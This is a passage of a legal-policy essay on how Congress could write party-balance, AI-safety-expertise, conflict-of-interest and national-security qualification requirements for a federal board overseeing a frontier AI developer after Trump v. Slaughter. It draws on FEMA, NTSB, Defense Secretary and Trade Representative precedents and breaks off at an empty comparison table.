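Before the Court ruled, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that if removal protection is unconstitutional, party limits are too. They considered two vacancies at the SEC, where no more than three of five commissioners may share a party, and concluded that in practice only the Senate could stop Trump from filling both seats with Republicans. They reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, Congress may not limit his power to dismiss officers. They inferred that Congress may not restrict his choice of candidates by party either, since both kinds of rule divide up the executive.

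Sharfman and Morgan predicted the outcome of *Slaughter* correctly, but their inference from removal limits to party limits is weak. A limit on dismissal keeps an officer in power against the President's wishes, but under a party limit the President still controls everyone who serves. If anything, *Slaughter* made party limits less of a burden on him, because a commissioner from the other party no longer has a secure term. Their reasoning would also invalidate a rule that the Attorney General must be a lawyer, since nothing in it is specific to party, and they do not explain why such rules would survive.

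A narrower version of their case, based on trust, would be more convincing. A President who must appoint people with engineering experience can still choose engineers of any political opinion, but once his own party has filled its share, a party limit excludes the people most likely to support his aims. Taft and Roberts both quoted President Ulysses Grant, who asked what faith an executive could put "in officials forced upon him". A court that wanted to strike down a party limit but keep expertise requirements would probably reason this way.

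In *Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium*, Spitalnick, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, accused Sharfman and Morgan of confusing the removal power with the appointment power. He argued that removal concerns the supervision of officers already at work, while appointment concerns who enters office, and that the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a part in appointments. He noted that the framers gave the President sole power over pardons, so they knew how to exclude the Senate. He concluded that Congress may define qualifications, as it has for the Attorney General, the head of FEMA and the Surgeon General.

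The distinction between the two powers is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. In giving consent, the Senate judges one person after the President has chosen, whereas both chambers pass a qualification clause into law beforehand. To support his conclusion, Spitalnick also needs Congress's power to create offices, which he invokes when he argues that a party limit merely defines the office. Like West's view, that argument has no obvious stopping point.

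Two of his other points are out of date. He noted that the Court had issued only emergency orders, which is no longer true. He also justified party balance by the SEC's "quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial functions", a description that lost most of its legal value with *Slaughter*. He is more persuasive in arguing that a party limit does not prevent a President from carrying out his program, since the President's party can hold a majority. With four of seven seats on an AI board, the President's allies could win every ordinary vote.

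*Slaughter* therefore doesn't settle the question for either side. A lower court could uphold a party limit without contradicting the ruling, or strike one down by extending it. The current majority seems unlikely to object to a modest expertise requirement, but it would probably be much more suspicious of a party limit, for the reason Grant gave.

### Why party balance no longer buys independence

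Party limits also used to help justify protecting commissioners from dismissal. The thinking was that a commission could more safely work at a distance from the President if neither party could fill every seat. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the protection for the bureau's single director. It contrasted the bureau with the FTC of 1935, which it described as a group of experts balanced between the parties. Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the bureau several members.

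The lack of a party limit could therefore hurt an agency. In the Fifth Circuit's *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), SpaceX and two other employers facing complaints of unfair labor practices argued that members of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which hears such complaints, were unlawfully protected from dismissal. By then the NLRB had stopped defending the protection. The appeals court left in place the orders halting the proceedings and warned against extending *Humphrey's Executor* to agencies that were not a "mirror image" of the FTC.

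One difference was that no statute requires party balance at the NLRB, as the legal blog 600 Camp's *NLRB and Humphrey's Executor* (2025) pointed out. The law firm Benesch explained that this mattered because a President could fill four of the five seats from his own party, which undermined the reason for treating the board as independent. The NLRB's wide executive powers also weighed against its independence, so a party-balance requirement alone might not have preserved that independence.

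In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited the SpaceX case as one of several competing interpretations of *Humphrey's Executor*, as evidence that nobody knew how to apply that precedent. Those interpretations no longer mattered once the Court had overruled it. A party limit on an AI board would not help protect its members from dismissal, and the President could defeat the limit's purpose by firing everyone from the other party. Sotomayor noted that this had happened at the FTC.

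Supporters of a party-balance requirement need a different justification. Members from the opposition could see the developer's safety tests, question the majority's decisions and publish dissents for as long as they kept their seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes a stronger mechanism, in which Congress requires more than a bare majority for certain decisions. If a seven-member board needed five votes to release a model and one party held at most four seats, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree. Such a rule can cause delay or deadlock, so it would make little sense to require five votes to withdraw a dangerous model.

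### Whether a company's board could escape the ruling

In a part of the opinion that Justice Thomas did not join, Roberts left room for exceptions because not every body that Congress creates has executive power. He mentioned bodies that only investigate and inform, and organizations with congressional charters, such as the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. He also treated the Federal Reserve separately. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold a rule that the President may dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors only for cause.

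The central-bank exception looks promising for a board that runs a company. In a May 2025 order quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), the justices called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those early banks were companies in which private investors owned most of the shares and the President could appoint only a fifth of the directors, according to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*. An AI developer with private shareholders and a few federal directors would in some ways resemble those banks more closely than the Federal Reserve does.

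Unfortunately for a drafter, the Supreme Court based the exception in *Cook* on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, not on corporate form. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* objects that the early banks sought profits and had no responsibility for monetary policy, so even the comparison between them and the Federal Reserve is loose. Frontier AI has no such tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) infers that the Court may look for founding-era models when other agencies claim protection. Four justices dissented in *Cook*, and one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, so a second exception for AI seems unlikely.

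That leaves the argument that a company's board has no executive power in the first place. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. By that measure, the answer depends on who owns the developer and what the board can do:

| Arrangement | Executive power? | Effect on a qualification clause |
|---|---|---|
| A board that can order a privately owned developer to stop training or withdraw a model | Almost certainly | The clause faces every objection above |
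| A board that manages a government-owned developer and has authority over nobody else | Unsettled, but likely if it also controls public money or military work | A drafter should expect the same objections |
| A few federal directors who sit with private directors and have only ordinary corporate powers | Perhaps not | Congress probably has more freedom, but the private directors can outvote them |
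| A panel that inspects the developer and reports to Congress | No | Congress can set the qualifications and even choose the members |

An AI board that decides whether to train a model and who may use it belongs in one of the first two rows. Congress could gain more control over the board's membership by limiting it to the powers in a lower row, but members chosen for their knowledge of the technology would then have less authority over it.

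## Write a requirement of technical or safety expertise

Technical expertise is the easiest of the three requirements to defend after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Wording the clause so that it keeps unqualified people off the board is harder.

### From "learned in the law" to safety engineering

The Judiciary Act of 1789 required the Attorney General and the government's attorney in each district to be "learned in the law." It did not specify years of practice or name anyone to examine candidates, so President Washington and the Senate judged for themselves who qualified. Congress has since dropped the phrase for the Attorney General, but the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, must still be learned in the law.

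Many of the regulatory commissions that Congress created later had a party limit but no expertise requirement, and critics complained about their members. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy, which found that presidents had too often used the seats to repay political debts. In the late 1970s a Senate committee proposed standard wording that would require every commission's members to be qualified "by reason of training, education or experience". Many boards now have a similar requirement. Such wording excludes hardly anyone, because a President can find some relevant experience in almost any career.

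### Safety boards and boards that run enterprises

Congress has set more specific qualifications for members of boards that deal with accidents and dangerous facilities. It asked mainly for management experience from board members of two large enterprises, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates electricity, and the Postal Service.

| Board | Who must qualify | Required background | Main work |
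|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | At least three of five members | Accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, transportation safety or transportation regulation | Investigates accidents and recommends changes |
| Chemical Safety Board | All five members | Accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, toxicology or air pollution regulation | Investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes |
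| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | All five members | Nuclear safety | Reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites and advises the Energy Secretary |
| TVA board | All nine directors | Management of a large organization | Oversees a power company |
| Postal Service governors | All nine governors | Public service, law, accounting or management of a large organization | Oversee the mail service |

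Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* section for the NTSB, the President must choose the three expert members for their "technical qualification, professional standing, and demonstrated knowledge" in one of the listed fields. Since the list includes transportation regulation, a lawyer who has spent a career on aviation rules can qualify. The Chemical Safety Board's statute applies nearly the same standard to every member. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section for the nuclear board sets the strictest standard by requiring "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", so both a nominee's knowledge and reputation among other specialists matter.

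NTSB experts must be appointed "on the basis of" their knowledge, while the nuclear board's members must come "from among" experts. The second wording is better for an AI board because it describes the members themselves rather than the President's reasons for choosing them. The difference could matter in a dispute, since Senators or a judge can check a nominee's career much more easily than a President's reasons.

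None of the three safety boards can order a private company to stop operating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, but its statute requires only that commissioners be citizens and that no more than three of the five belong to one party. Congress has therefore not limited expertise requirements to its most powerful boards. An opponent could argue that an AI board can rely on expert staff, as the nuclear commission does.

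The enterprise boards partly support that argument. A TVA director must have management expertise from a large corporate, government or academic organization but need not know about electricity. The directors choose a chief executive, who hires the engineers. The Postal Service governors likewise choose the Postmaster General. A board that runs an AI developer could appoint a technically skilled chief executive and focus on budgets and strategy.

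I doubt this would be enough for an AI board that also decides whether to release a model. TVA operates nuclear plants, but a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, checks their safety. If no other agency reviews the AI board's decisions, its members must be able to recognize when the company's own engineers are wrong or leaving out facts. The board also needs management experience, since being good at research doesn't prepare anyone to run a company with thousands of employees. A seven-member board could reserve four seats for technical experts and two for experienced managers.

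The management requirement for an AI board should not be as high as the one in the postal statute, which requires at least four governors to have shown ability in managing organizations with 50,000 or more employees. Few American organizations are that large. TVA's statute requires directors to affirm support for the corporation's objectives. A similar test of belief would be a mistake for an AI board, because people who know the technology well disagree about how dangerous it is.

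### The FEMA Administrator

Michael Brown led FEMA when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. He had joined the agency in 2001 as its general counsel, after working for an Arabian horse association. A Senate committee later concluded that he had lacked the leadership skills for the job. In 2006 Congress required future administrators to have "a demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security" and five years of executive leadership and management experience. The first requirement might not have excluded Brown, because he had spent about two years in senior posts at FEMA before he took charge.

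In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006), issued on October 4, President George W. Bush objected that the requirement ruled out "a large portion of those persons best qualified by experience and knowledge". The phrase closely follows the Justice Department's 1996 objection to the restriction on the U.S. Trade Representative. The earlier objection made sense because that restriction barred people who had advised foreign governments in trade negotiations, which excluded many experienced trade lawyers. The same objection makes much less sense against a rule that requires experience, and the law blog Balkinization (2006) ridiculed it for that reason.

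Bush did not say outright that he would ignore the requirement. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, protested two days later, citing FEMA's poor performance during Katrina (Government Executive, *Bush, lawmakers at odds over qualifications for FEMA chief*, 2006). That December, Bush made the same objection in almost the same words to the new qualifications for Postal Service governors. He had a better case there because of the 50,000-employee threshold.

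For many years the dispute made no practical difference. The Senate confirmed Craig Fugate, Brock Long, Peter Gaynor and Deanne Criswell between 2009 and 2021, and each had already run a state or city emergency agency. The statute may have encouraged these choices, but so did the memory of Katrina. President Clinton had also chosen a state emergency director, James Lee Witt, in 1993, when no law required it.

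Compliance broke down in 2025. President Trump put Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL and Republican congressional candidate, in charge of FEMA's disaster recovery division. That post does not require Senate confirmation, but its holder becomes acting administrator if the agency has no permanent or deputy administrator. *How a fired FEMA leader got a second chance from Trump* (Frank, 2026) reported that Hamilton had no emergency management experience. The administration fired him in May 2025, the day after he told Congress that FEMA should survive. His successor, David Richardson, also had no emergency management experience when he took over, according to Insurance Journal's *FEMA Chief Resigns After Six Months, Criticism Over Floods* (2025).

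In May 2026 Trump nominated Hamilton as permanent administrator, so the requirement now applied to him directly. Critics told Frank that the nomination violated the 2006 law, while the Department of Homeland Security said that he met every statutory requirement. Hamilton appeared at a June hearing with nine other nominees. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that considering so many at once made proper scrutiny harder, according to The Yeshiva World's *Fired FEMA Chief Returns as Trump’s Nominee to Lead Embattled Agency* (2026). In July the committee's Republicans and one Democrat, John Fetterman, voted for him and six Democrats voted against, as Frank reported in *FEMA nominee wins committee approval over Democratic opposition* (2026). The full Senate confirmed him with 73 other nominees on August 7, largely along party lines, according to Frank's *FEMA overhaul now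 likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (2026).

It is debatable whether this broke the law. Hamilton had led FEMA for 15 weeks when he was nominated, but in a temporary post that let him run the agency without meeting the requirement. A supporter could say that he had shown his ability there, and a former senior FEMA official and the president of the emergency managers' U.S. association both praised him.

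Something similar happened with a more precise rule, which requires the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement to have at least five years of professional experience in law enforcement and five in management. When President Bush nominated Julie Myers in 2005, some senators thought she fell short. Bush appointed her temporarily during a Senate recess, and the Senate confirmed her in December 2007, after she had done the job for nearly two years. An AI board statute should say that temporary service on the board does not count toward the required experience.

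### Which members must qualify, and how

Requiring expertise of every member is the simplest rule, and it prevents a President from appointing two or three experts and a majority who know nothing about AI. But it would exclude people the board needs, such as a former chief executive or a lawyer who understands government contracts. Requiring expertise for a majority of seats, as the NTSB's statute does, is better. It is also easier to defend under *Myers*, because the drafter can match each group of seats to particular duties.

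A minimum number of experts is hard to enforce while seats are vacant. Suppose a statute requires at least four experts among seven members, and the President begins by appointing three people with no technical background. He can say that the experts will come later, and it is hard to identify which appointment broke the rule. A cap on non-experts is clearer. If no appointment may result in more than three members without the required experience, the fourth such nominee is plainly ineligible. A suitable quorum requirement would discourage the President from leaving the expert seats empty.

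The next choice is between a general standard and a fixed number of years. General wording can remain suitable as the technology changes, while a list of skills may be out of date by the time a later President fills a seat. It also gives the President more room, which makes a constitutional challenge less likely to succeed. But the general word "demonstrated" did little to settle the argument over Hamilton. A number gives senators something definite to check, although they can still disagree about which jobs count, as they did over Myers. I would use a modest number and describe the qualifying work in some detail.

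A degree is a poor test of AI expertise, though it is easier to verify than experience. Some capable AI engineers and security specialists have no doctorate, and a doctorate in computer science may not involve testing large models. Congress faced a similar problem with the Under Secretary for Health at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who originally had to be a doctor of medicine. A House committee complained that this excluded talented health-care executives, and Congress removed the requirement in 2004. It also began requiring only one of three listed abilities instead of all three. An AI statute should likewise accept either academic or practical work and let a nominee qualify in any one of several fields.

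### Who decides that a nominee qualifies

The FEMA statute does not assign anyone to decide whether a nominee meets its standard, so the President and then the Senate decide. Leaving the decision to them is the safest course constitutionally, but Hamilton's confirmation suggests that it does little to restrain a President with a friendly Senate majority.

An outside panel of scientists would probably judge technical work better. Attorney General Amos Akerman wrote in 1871 that he was not prepared to call it unconstitutional to limit selection to people an examining board had found qualified, but he was considering rules for the civil service, not for principal officers. A panel for an AI board would be much safer if it only gave the Senate an advisory opinion after the President announced a nominee.

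The Senate can do a lot to check nominees' credentials without a new statute. Its committee could ask each nominee to list the jobs and projects that meet the requirement, with dates and the names of people who can confirm them. It could publish the answers and refuse to consider AI board nominees in large groups. When 74 nominations come up in one vote, a senator who doubts one nominee's credentials can't vote against that person alone.

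### What counts as expertise in AI

No licensing body certifies people to judge frontier AI, and job titles are unreliable, because someone with "AI safety" in their title may work on anything from writing policy papers to testing whether a model can help make a weapon. The statute should therefore describe the work:

| Field | Work that should count | Work that should not count alone |
|---|---|---|
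| Model evaluation: testing what a model can do and how it behaves | Designing or leading tests for dangerous abilities, deception or loss of control | Using AI products in a business, or marketing test results |
| Alignment: making a model act as its developers and users intend | Research on training methods, on a model's internal workings or on human oversight of AI | General commentary on AI ethics |
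| Security: protecting AI models and the systems around them | Defending a major computer network, preventing theft of a model, or containing AI agents | Holding a security clearance without doing technical work |

The technical seats are for people who can examine a test themselves and say why it might have missed something. People can reasonably disagree about where to draw these lines. A philosopher who has written carefully about AI goals may understand a dispute over alignment better than an engineer who has only tuned chatbots. The board could hire that philosopher as an adviser, or the philosopher could be appointed to a seat without a technical requirement.

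People who build models are a harder case. They often know best how a system will fail, and including them would give the President many more candidates. But a President could then fill every technical seat with people who had only ever worked on making models more capable. The drafter could count development work only if it included substantial testing or safety work, which many senior engineers have done.

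A requirement of five years in alignment alone would leave few candidates, because the field was small five years ago. It would also exclude an experienced security engineer who moved to AI in 2024. A better rule would accept five years in any of the three fields, including at least two on advanced AI systems. The core of the clause could then read:

> (1) No appointment may result in more than three members who lack the experience described in paragraph (2).
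>
> (2) The experience is five years of professional work testing the capabilities or behavior of AI systems, researching how to make them act as intended, or protecting computer systems or AI models from theft, sabotage or misuse. The five years must include two years of such work on advanced AI systems.
>
> (3) Service on the Board, including temporary service, does not count toward this experience.

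The statute would also have to define "advanced AI systems". It should define them by what they can do rather than by the computing power used to train them, because the same amount of computing power produces stronger models as training methods improve. It might also be sensible to require recent work, but the requirement should not exclude someone who has spent the past few years in government.

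### Experts who own shares in AI companies

Many people who meet this requirement will have worked for AI companies that paid them partly in shares or options. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 208) makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know that it will directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The law also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children, and any outside employer, including one that has only given the official leave, as well as those of any company with which the official is discussing a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five for a willful violation.

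For most federal experts, the usual remedy is recusal, or staying out of the decision. That would not work well here because almost every major decision by the AI board would affect the developer's value, and many would affect its rivals too. If the board delayed a strong model by six months, a competitor could gain customers, so a member with shares in that competitor would probably have to recuse as well. If all four experts had to recuse themselves from a release decision, the board would be worse off than one with no expertise requirement, because the public would think that experts had made the decision.

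Section 208 allows an appointing official to waive the conflict if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. Federal regulations also exempt most diversified investment funds and, in matters involving specific companies, up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares. The $15,000 exemption does not cover shares in a private company. A waiver for an expert with millions of dollars in one AI company would be difficult to justify.

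That leaves divestiture, which means selling the shares. The Office of Government Ethics reviews each nominee's finances before confirmation, and the nominee normally agrees in writing what to sell and by when. The office can issue a certificate of divestiture under section 1043 of the tax code, which lets an official postpone the capital gains tax if the certificate is issued before the sale and the proceeds go into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. On shares worth $4 million that cost almost nothing, a 20 percent federal tax would be about $800,000, so a candidate might turn down the job without the certificate.

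A certificate postpones tax on capital gains but not on pay, which includes the profit from exercising some employee options. A private company may restrict who can buy its shares, so an expert might have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. The expert may also have to give up unvested shares, which are shares not yet earned. Joining the board could therefore cost an expert a large sum, and the people with the most recent experience would often lose the most.

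Selling also does not immediately end every tie with a former employer. Federal ethics rules generally bar officials for one year from matters in which a recent employer is a party, unless an ethics official authorizes them to take part. The period is two years if the employer gave them an extraordinary payment when they left. A board that runs a single developer would have to plan for this before recruiting that developer's former staff.

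Congress could add stricter rules of its own, and existing statutes offer several models:

- Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may not be employees of the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them.
- The public members of special boards of inquiry into air accidents may not have a financial interest in an aviation enterprise involved in the accident, under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 1112*.
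- TVA directors must disclose their energy investments to Congress but do not have to sell them.

Disclosure alone seems too weak for people who could move the value of a whole industry. But a ban on anyone who has recently worked for an AI developer would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people the expertise clause is meant to attract. The Justice Department's complaint about excluding those "best qualified by experience and knowledge" would be a strong objection to such a ban. Congress waived a similar restriction in 1997 so that Charlene Barshefsky, who had advised the Canadian government as a private lawyer, could become Trade Representative.

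The nuclear board's approach suits an AI board better. A drafter could prohibit members from holding shares or options in frontier AI developers, or promises of future employment from them. New members would have 90 days to sell, during which they could not vote on matters affecting those companies. This rule restricts what members may own while in office rather than whom the President may nominate, so it should face fewer Appointments Clause objections than a ban based on past employment.

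Section 208 also attributes to an official the financial interests of any organization that the official serves as a director. In 1996 OLC concluded that this could prevent government employees from sitting on outside organizations' boards as part of their official duties unless a statute allowed it. If the developer stayed a private company and the AI board's members became its directors, they might be disqualified from the decisions they were appointed to make. The statute creating the board should expressly authorize them to serve in both roles and to take part in those decisions.

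## Write a requirement of national-security credentials

An engineer who can test a frontier model may know little about how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal it or what a hostile army could do with it. If the AI board controls who may use the developer's models and how the company guards them, then under *Myers* knowledge of national security is clearly relevant to the board's duties. A drafter can require a career in national security, a security clearance or a record without foreign ties, and the career requirement is by far the safest.

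### Intelligence and nuclear officials

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence* section, anyone the President nominates for the post "shall have extensive national security expertise". The section doesn't define that expertise or set a minimum number of years. The Code's *Deputy Directors of National Intelligence* section requires the DNI's principal deputy to have "extensive national security experience and management expertise". "Experience" is the better word for an AI board because senators can check which jobs a nominee has held, while almost anyone who has followed the subject for years can claim expertise.

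The DNI's clause seems to exclude few people. Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman and Army Reserve officer, took the post in February 2025 without a career in intelligence, after the Senate confirmed her 52 to 48. Critics thought her unqualified, while supporters could point to her military service and House committee work, and neither side could settle the argument by citing the statute.

Congress required more of the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Principal officers* (2023) section, this official must have an "extensive background in national security, organizational management, and appropriate technical fields", and must also be well qualified to manage the agency's main programs. Because of the word "and", neither a retired general without a technical background nor a physicist without management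 experience qualifies.

This is probably the closest model in current law, because the agency also has to keep a dangerous technology working and secret. But it covers only one post, while an AI board would need seven such people, and few of those who have built or tested advanced AI have also held a senior security job. Requiring both kinds of experience would better suit the developer's chief executive, if the board appoints one. A chief executive who answers to the board would probably be an inferior officer, and even Volokh accepts that Congress can set qualifications for inferior officers.

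Congress used to limit the number of military officers at the top of the CIA. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Director of Central Intelligence* (1997) section, no more than one of the director and two deputies could be a commissioned officer, active or retired. Congress repealed that section in 2004, in the same law that created the DNI. The U.S. Code's *Officers serving in certain intelligence positions* section now implies that an officer may be the CIA's director or deputy director. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026), which sets out the appointment rules for each intelligence post, gives no military limit for the CIA director either. The surviving limit applies to the DNI and the principal deputy, only one of whom may be an officer "in active status", so retired officers no longer count toward it.

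Serving military officers pose a particular difficulty for an AI board. The law frees an officer who runs the CIA from the Defense Secretary's supervision, but the Secretary can still reassign that officer. A general on the AI board would have the same reason to please the Pentagon, which might be one of the developer's largest customers. Excluding active-duty officers and admitting retired ones would be simpler.

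### The Secretary of Defense and the three waivers

The best-known disqualification in this field applies to the Secretary of Defense, who must come "from civilian life". Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, a former officer of the regular armed forces must wait seven years after leaving active duty, or ten years if the officer reached the rank of brigadier general or its naval equivalent. The rule does not cover former enlisted personnel.

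Congress introduced the restriction in 1947, when it was unifying the armed services and some legislators feared that the combined military would escape civilian control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021), the original wait was ten years for all regular officers, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2008 cut it to seven. Congress later restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals.

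A President who wants someone the rule excludes can ask Congress to pass a law making an exception. Congress has done this three times:

- In September 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman asked for an exception for General George Marshall. Congress agreed, but added a statement that "no additional appointments of military men to that office shall be approved".
- In 2017 Congress made an exception for James Mattis, a retired Marine general whom President Trump had chosen.
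- In January 2021 it made another for Lloyd Austin, President Biden's choice, who had retired from the Army in 2016.

The House approved the Austin waiver by 326 votes to 78 and the Senate by 69 to 27, both on the day after Biden's inauguration (Dickstein, 2021, *Senate, House pass waiver for Austin, clearing way for confirmation*). *Public Law 117-1* (U.S. Congress, 2021) applies to the first person nominated after noon on January 20, 2021, "and to no other person", but does not name Austin.

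The Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for an Exception to a Limitation Against Appointment of Persons* (2021), illustrates how such a rule weakens. Susan Collins, a Republican, had voted for the Mattis waiver as a "one-time exception". She opposed the next waiver, for Austin, as part of "an unwelcome trend", but said she would vote to confirm him. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, opposed both waivers while praising Austin, and read out the statement from 1950, which did not legally bind later Congresses. Most senators evidently found it hard to reject a respected nominee on a general principle.

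The rule seems to have some force, since all three Presidents obtained a waiver instead of ignoring it. One reason must be that the rule is easy to check. Anyone can work out how long ago a general retired, whereas people could argue at length about whether Cameron Hamilton had "demonstrated ability" in emergency management. Going ahead without a waiver also carried some legal risk. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Senate might consider a nominee who was still ineligible, and that the legal consequences were unclear.

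A waiver is also harder to get than a confirmation. It has to pass the House, and the Senate required three-fifths of its members to approve the Austin bill, while a nominee needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A President whose party held 52 Senate seats could therefore get an unqualified friend confirmed to the AI board under a vague clause, but might fail to get a waiver from a precise one. Nachmany would object that this gives the House a vote on an individual appointment. Supporters of the AI board would see that as an advantage, but it also gives courts a reason to be more skeptical of the clause.

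The AI board's statute does not need a waiver procedure, because Congress can always pass an exception. A provision allowing a Senate committee to waive the requirement would probably be invalid, since Congress generally has to change legal rights by passing a law. The Reagan Foundation's *Congress should recommit to civilian control of the military* proposed that once Congress has granted a waiver for one senior Pentagon official, it should grant none for the others. An equivalent rule for the AI board would allow no more than one member with a waiver at a time. A later Congress could override that limit, but it would have to do so openly.

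### Why a security clearance is a poor test

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information. It is useful as a credential because it is a matter of record and follows a background investigation. Its drawback is that the President's own subordinates grant it.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the independent board that hears appeals from dismissed federal employees could not reconsider the denial of a security clearance. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a nuclear submarine base who had convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Court traced the President's authority over classified information mainly to his constitutional role as commander in chief and said that this authority does not depend on a statute. It also said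 that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might leak secrets is a judgment for the executive branch.

The Court left Congress some room to legislate on the subject, and Congress has made the DNI responsible for uniform standards of access to the most sensitive intelligence, but "subject to the direction of the President". A clearance requirement would therefore hardly restrain a President who wanted to appoint a loyal amateur, because he could direct officials to grant the clearance. He could also revoke clearances. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. If the statute had required board members to hold a clearance, the revocations would have made these experienced people ineligible.

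The effect on AI researchers would be worse. People cannot apply for a clearance by themselves. A government agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them, and most researchers at AI companies and universities have never needed one. The wording makes a large difference:

| Wording | Who could join the board | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds a security clearance" when nominated | Mostly serving officials, military officers and contractors | Excludes most civilian AI researchers, and former officials whose clearances have ended |
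| "Is eligible for a security clearance" | Anyone who could pass an investigation, or anyone an agency has already approved, depending on how a court reads it | Leaves the decision to the executive branch, and its meaning is unclear |
| "Must obtain a security clearance within 180 days" | Anyone the Senate confirms | An agency could empty a seat by refusing a clearance or taking too long |

Requiring that a nominee already "holds" a clearance is the worst choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 civilian researchers meet the technical requirement and 250 of them have a clearance. The clearance requirement would exclude 95 percent of the candidates without any check of whether they are trustworthy. It would also favor people from companies that already do military work, which is an odd bias for a board that may have to decide how much military work the developer should do.

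"Is eligible for" is better if the statute makes clear that an agency must have decided on the nominee's eligibility. The White House already has nominees investigated, so an agency could decide before the Senate votes. Even then, the requirement would protect the Senate only if the President's officials were willing to tell him that his nominee had failed.

A deadline lets in the most people, but if a member who has no clearance after 180 days automatically loses the seat, a security official could remove that member by not processing the file. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss members anyway, but he has to do it himself and answer for it. An unexplained clearance delay would let him remove a member without taking responsibility.

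The simplest solution is to leave clearances out of the qualification clause, as Congress did in the clauses for the DNI and the nuclear administrator. The AI board's statute could instead bar members without clearance from classified discussions and require the responsible agency to decide on each member's access within a fixed time. But if the intelligence agencies warned that a foreign government was about to steal a model, a member without clearance could not see the evidence or sensibly vote on the response. A seven-member board could manage with one or two members waiting for a decision, but not with five.

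A citizenship requirement would exclude some strong candidates, because many leading AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. It is still easy to defend for officials who control a technology with military uses, provided that naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as natural-born citizens. Agencies normally give full clearances only to citizens, and Congress has required citizenship for other posts, including seats on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

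### Foreign clients and the Trade Representative

A drafter worried about foreign influence may want to exclude people who have worked for foreign governments. Congress tried this for the U.S. Trade Representative in the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act barred from the office anyone who had directly represented, helped or advised a foreign government or foreign political party in trade talks or a trade dispute with the United States. The bar had no time limit, so one case as a young lawyer could disqualify someone for life.

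President Clinton had promised to follow the rule, but then wanted to appoint Charlene Barshefsky, the acting Trade Representative, who had once advised Canada. On July 1, 1996, the Justice Department's OLC told the White House in *Constitutionality of Statute Governing Appointment of United States Trade Representative* (1996) that the rule was unconstitutional and had no legal effect.

OLC gave three reasons. First, the restriction excluded so many experienced trade lawyers that it failed Attorney General Akerman's 1871 standard that qualifications must leave "ample room for choice". Second, the Trade Representative deals with foreign governments, and the Constitution largely assigns foreign relations to the President. Third, the post is in the Executive Office of the President and involves advising him closely, so he needs wide freedom in filling it.

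No court decided whether OLC was right, because Congress passed a waiver for Barshefsky in 1997. It passed another in 2017, as part of a spending bill, for Robert Lighthizer, who had done legal work for foreign clients. As with the Defense Secretary, a precise rule made Presidents deal with Congress even though their lawyers had an argument for ignoring the rule. But both trade lawyers got the job, and legislators find it harder to vote against a waiver when it is attached to a large spending bill.

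OLC's second and third reasons apply less strongly to an AI board. A seven-member board outside the Executive Office is not a personal adviser to the President, and most of its work would concern a company in the United States. The foreign-affairs argument would be stronger if the board decided which foreign governments could use the developer's models. A drafter can reduce that risk by leaving those decisions to the President or the Commerce Department, which already handles export controls.

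The first reason applies fully here. Funds owned by Gulf governments have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a ban on anyone who had worked for a company with foreign-government investors would exclude nearly everyone with recent experience at those developers. Most of these employees never met the investors and had no say in accepting their money. A ban on anyone who had advised a foreign government about AI would exclude other valuable people, including safety researchers who have helped Britain's AI Security Institute test models.

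The following cases compare a lifetime ban on anyone who has worked for or advised a foreign government, or a company in which one has invested, with a rule limited to current ties:

| Candidate | Lifetime ban | Rule on current ties |
|---|---|---|
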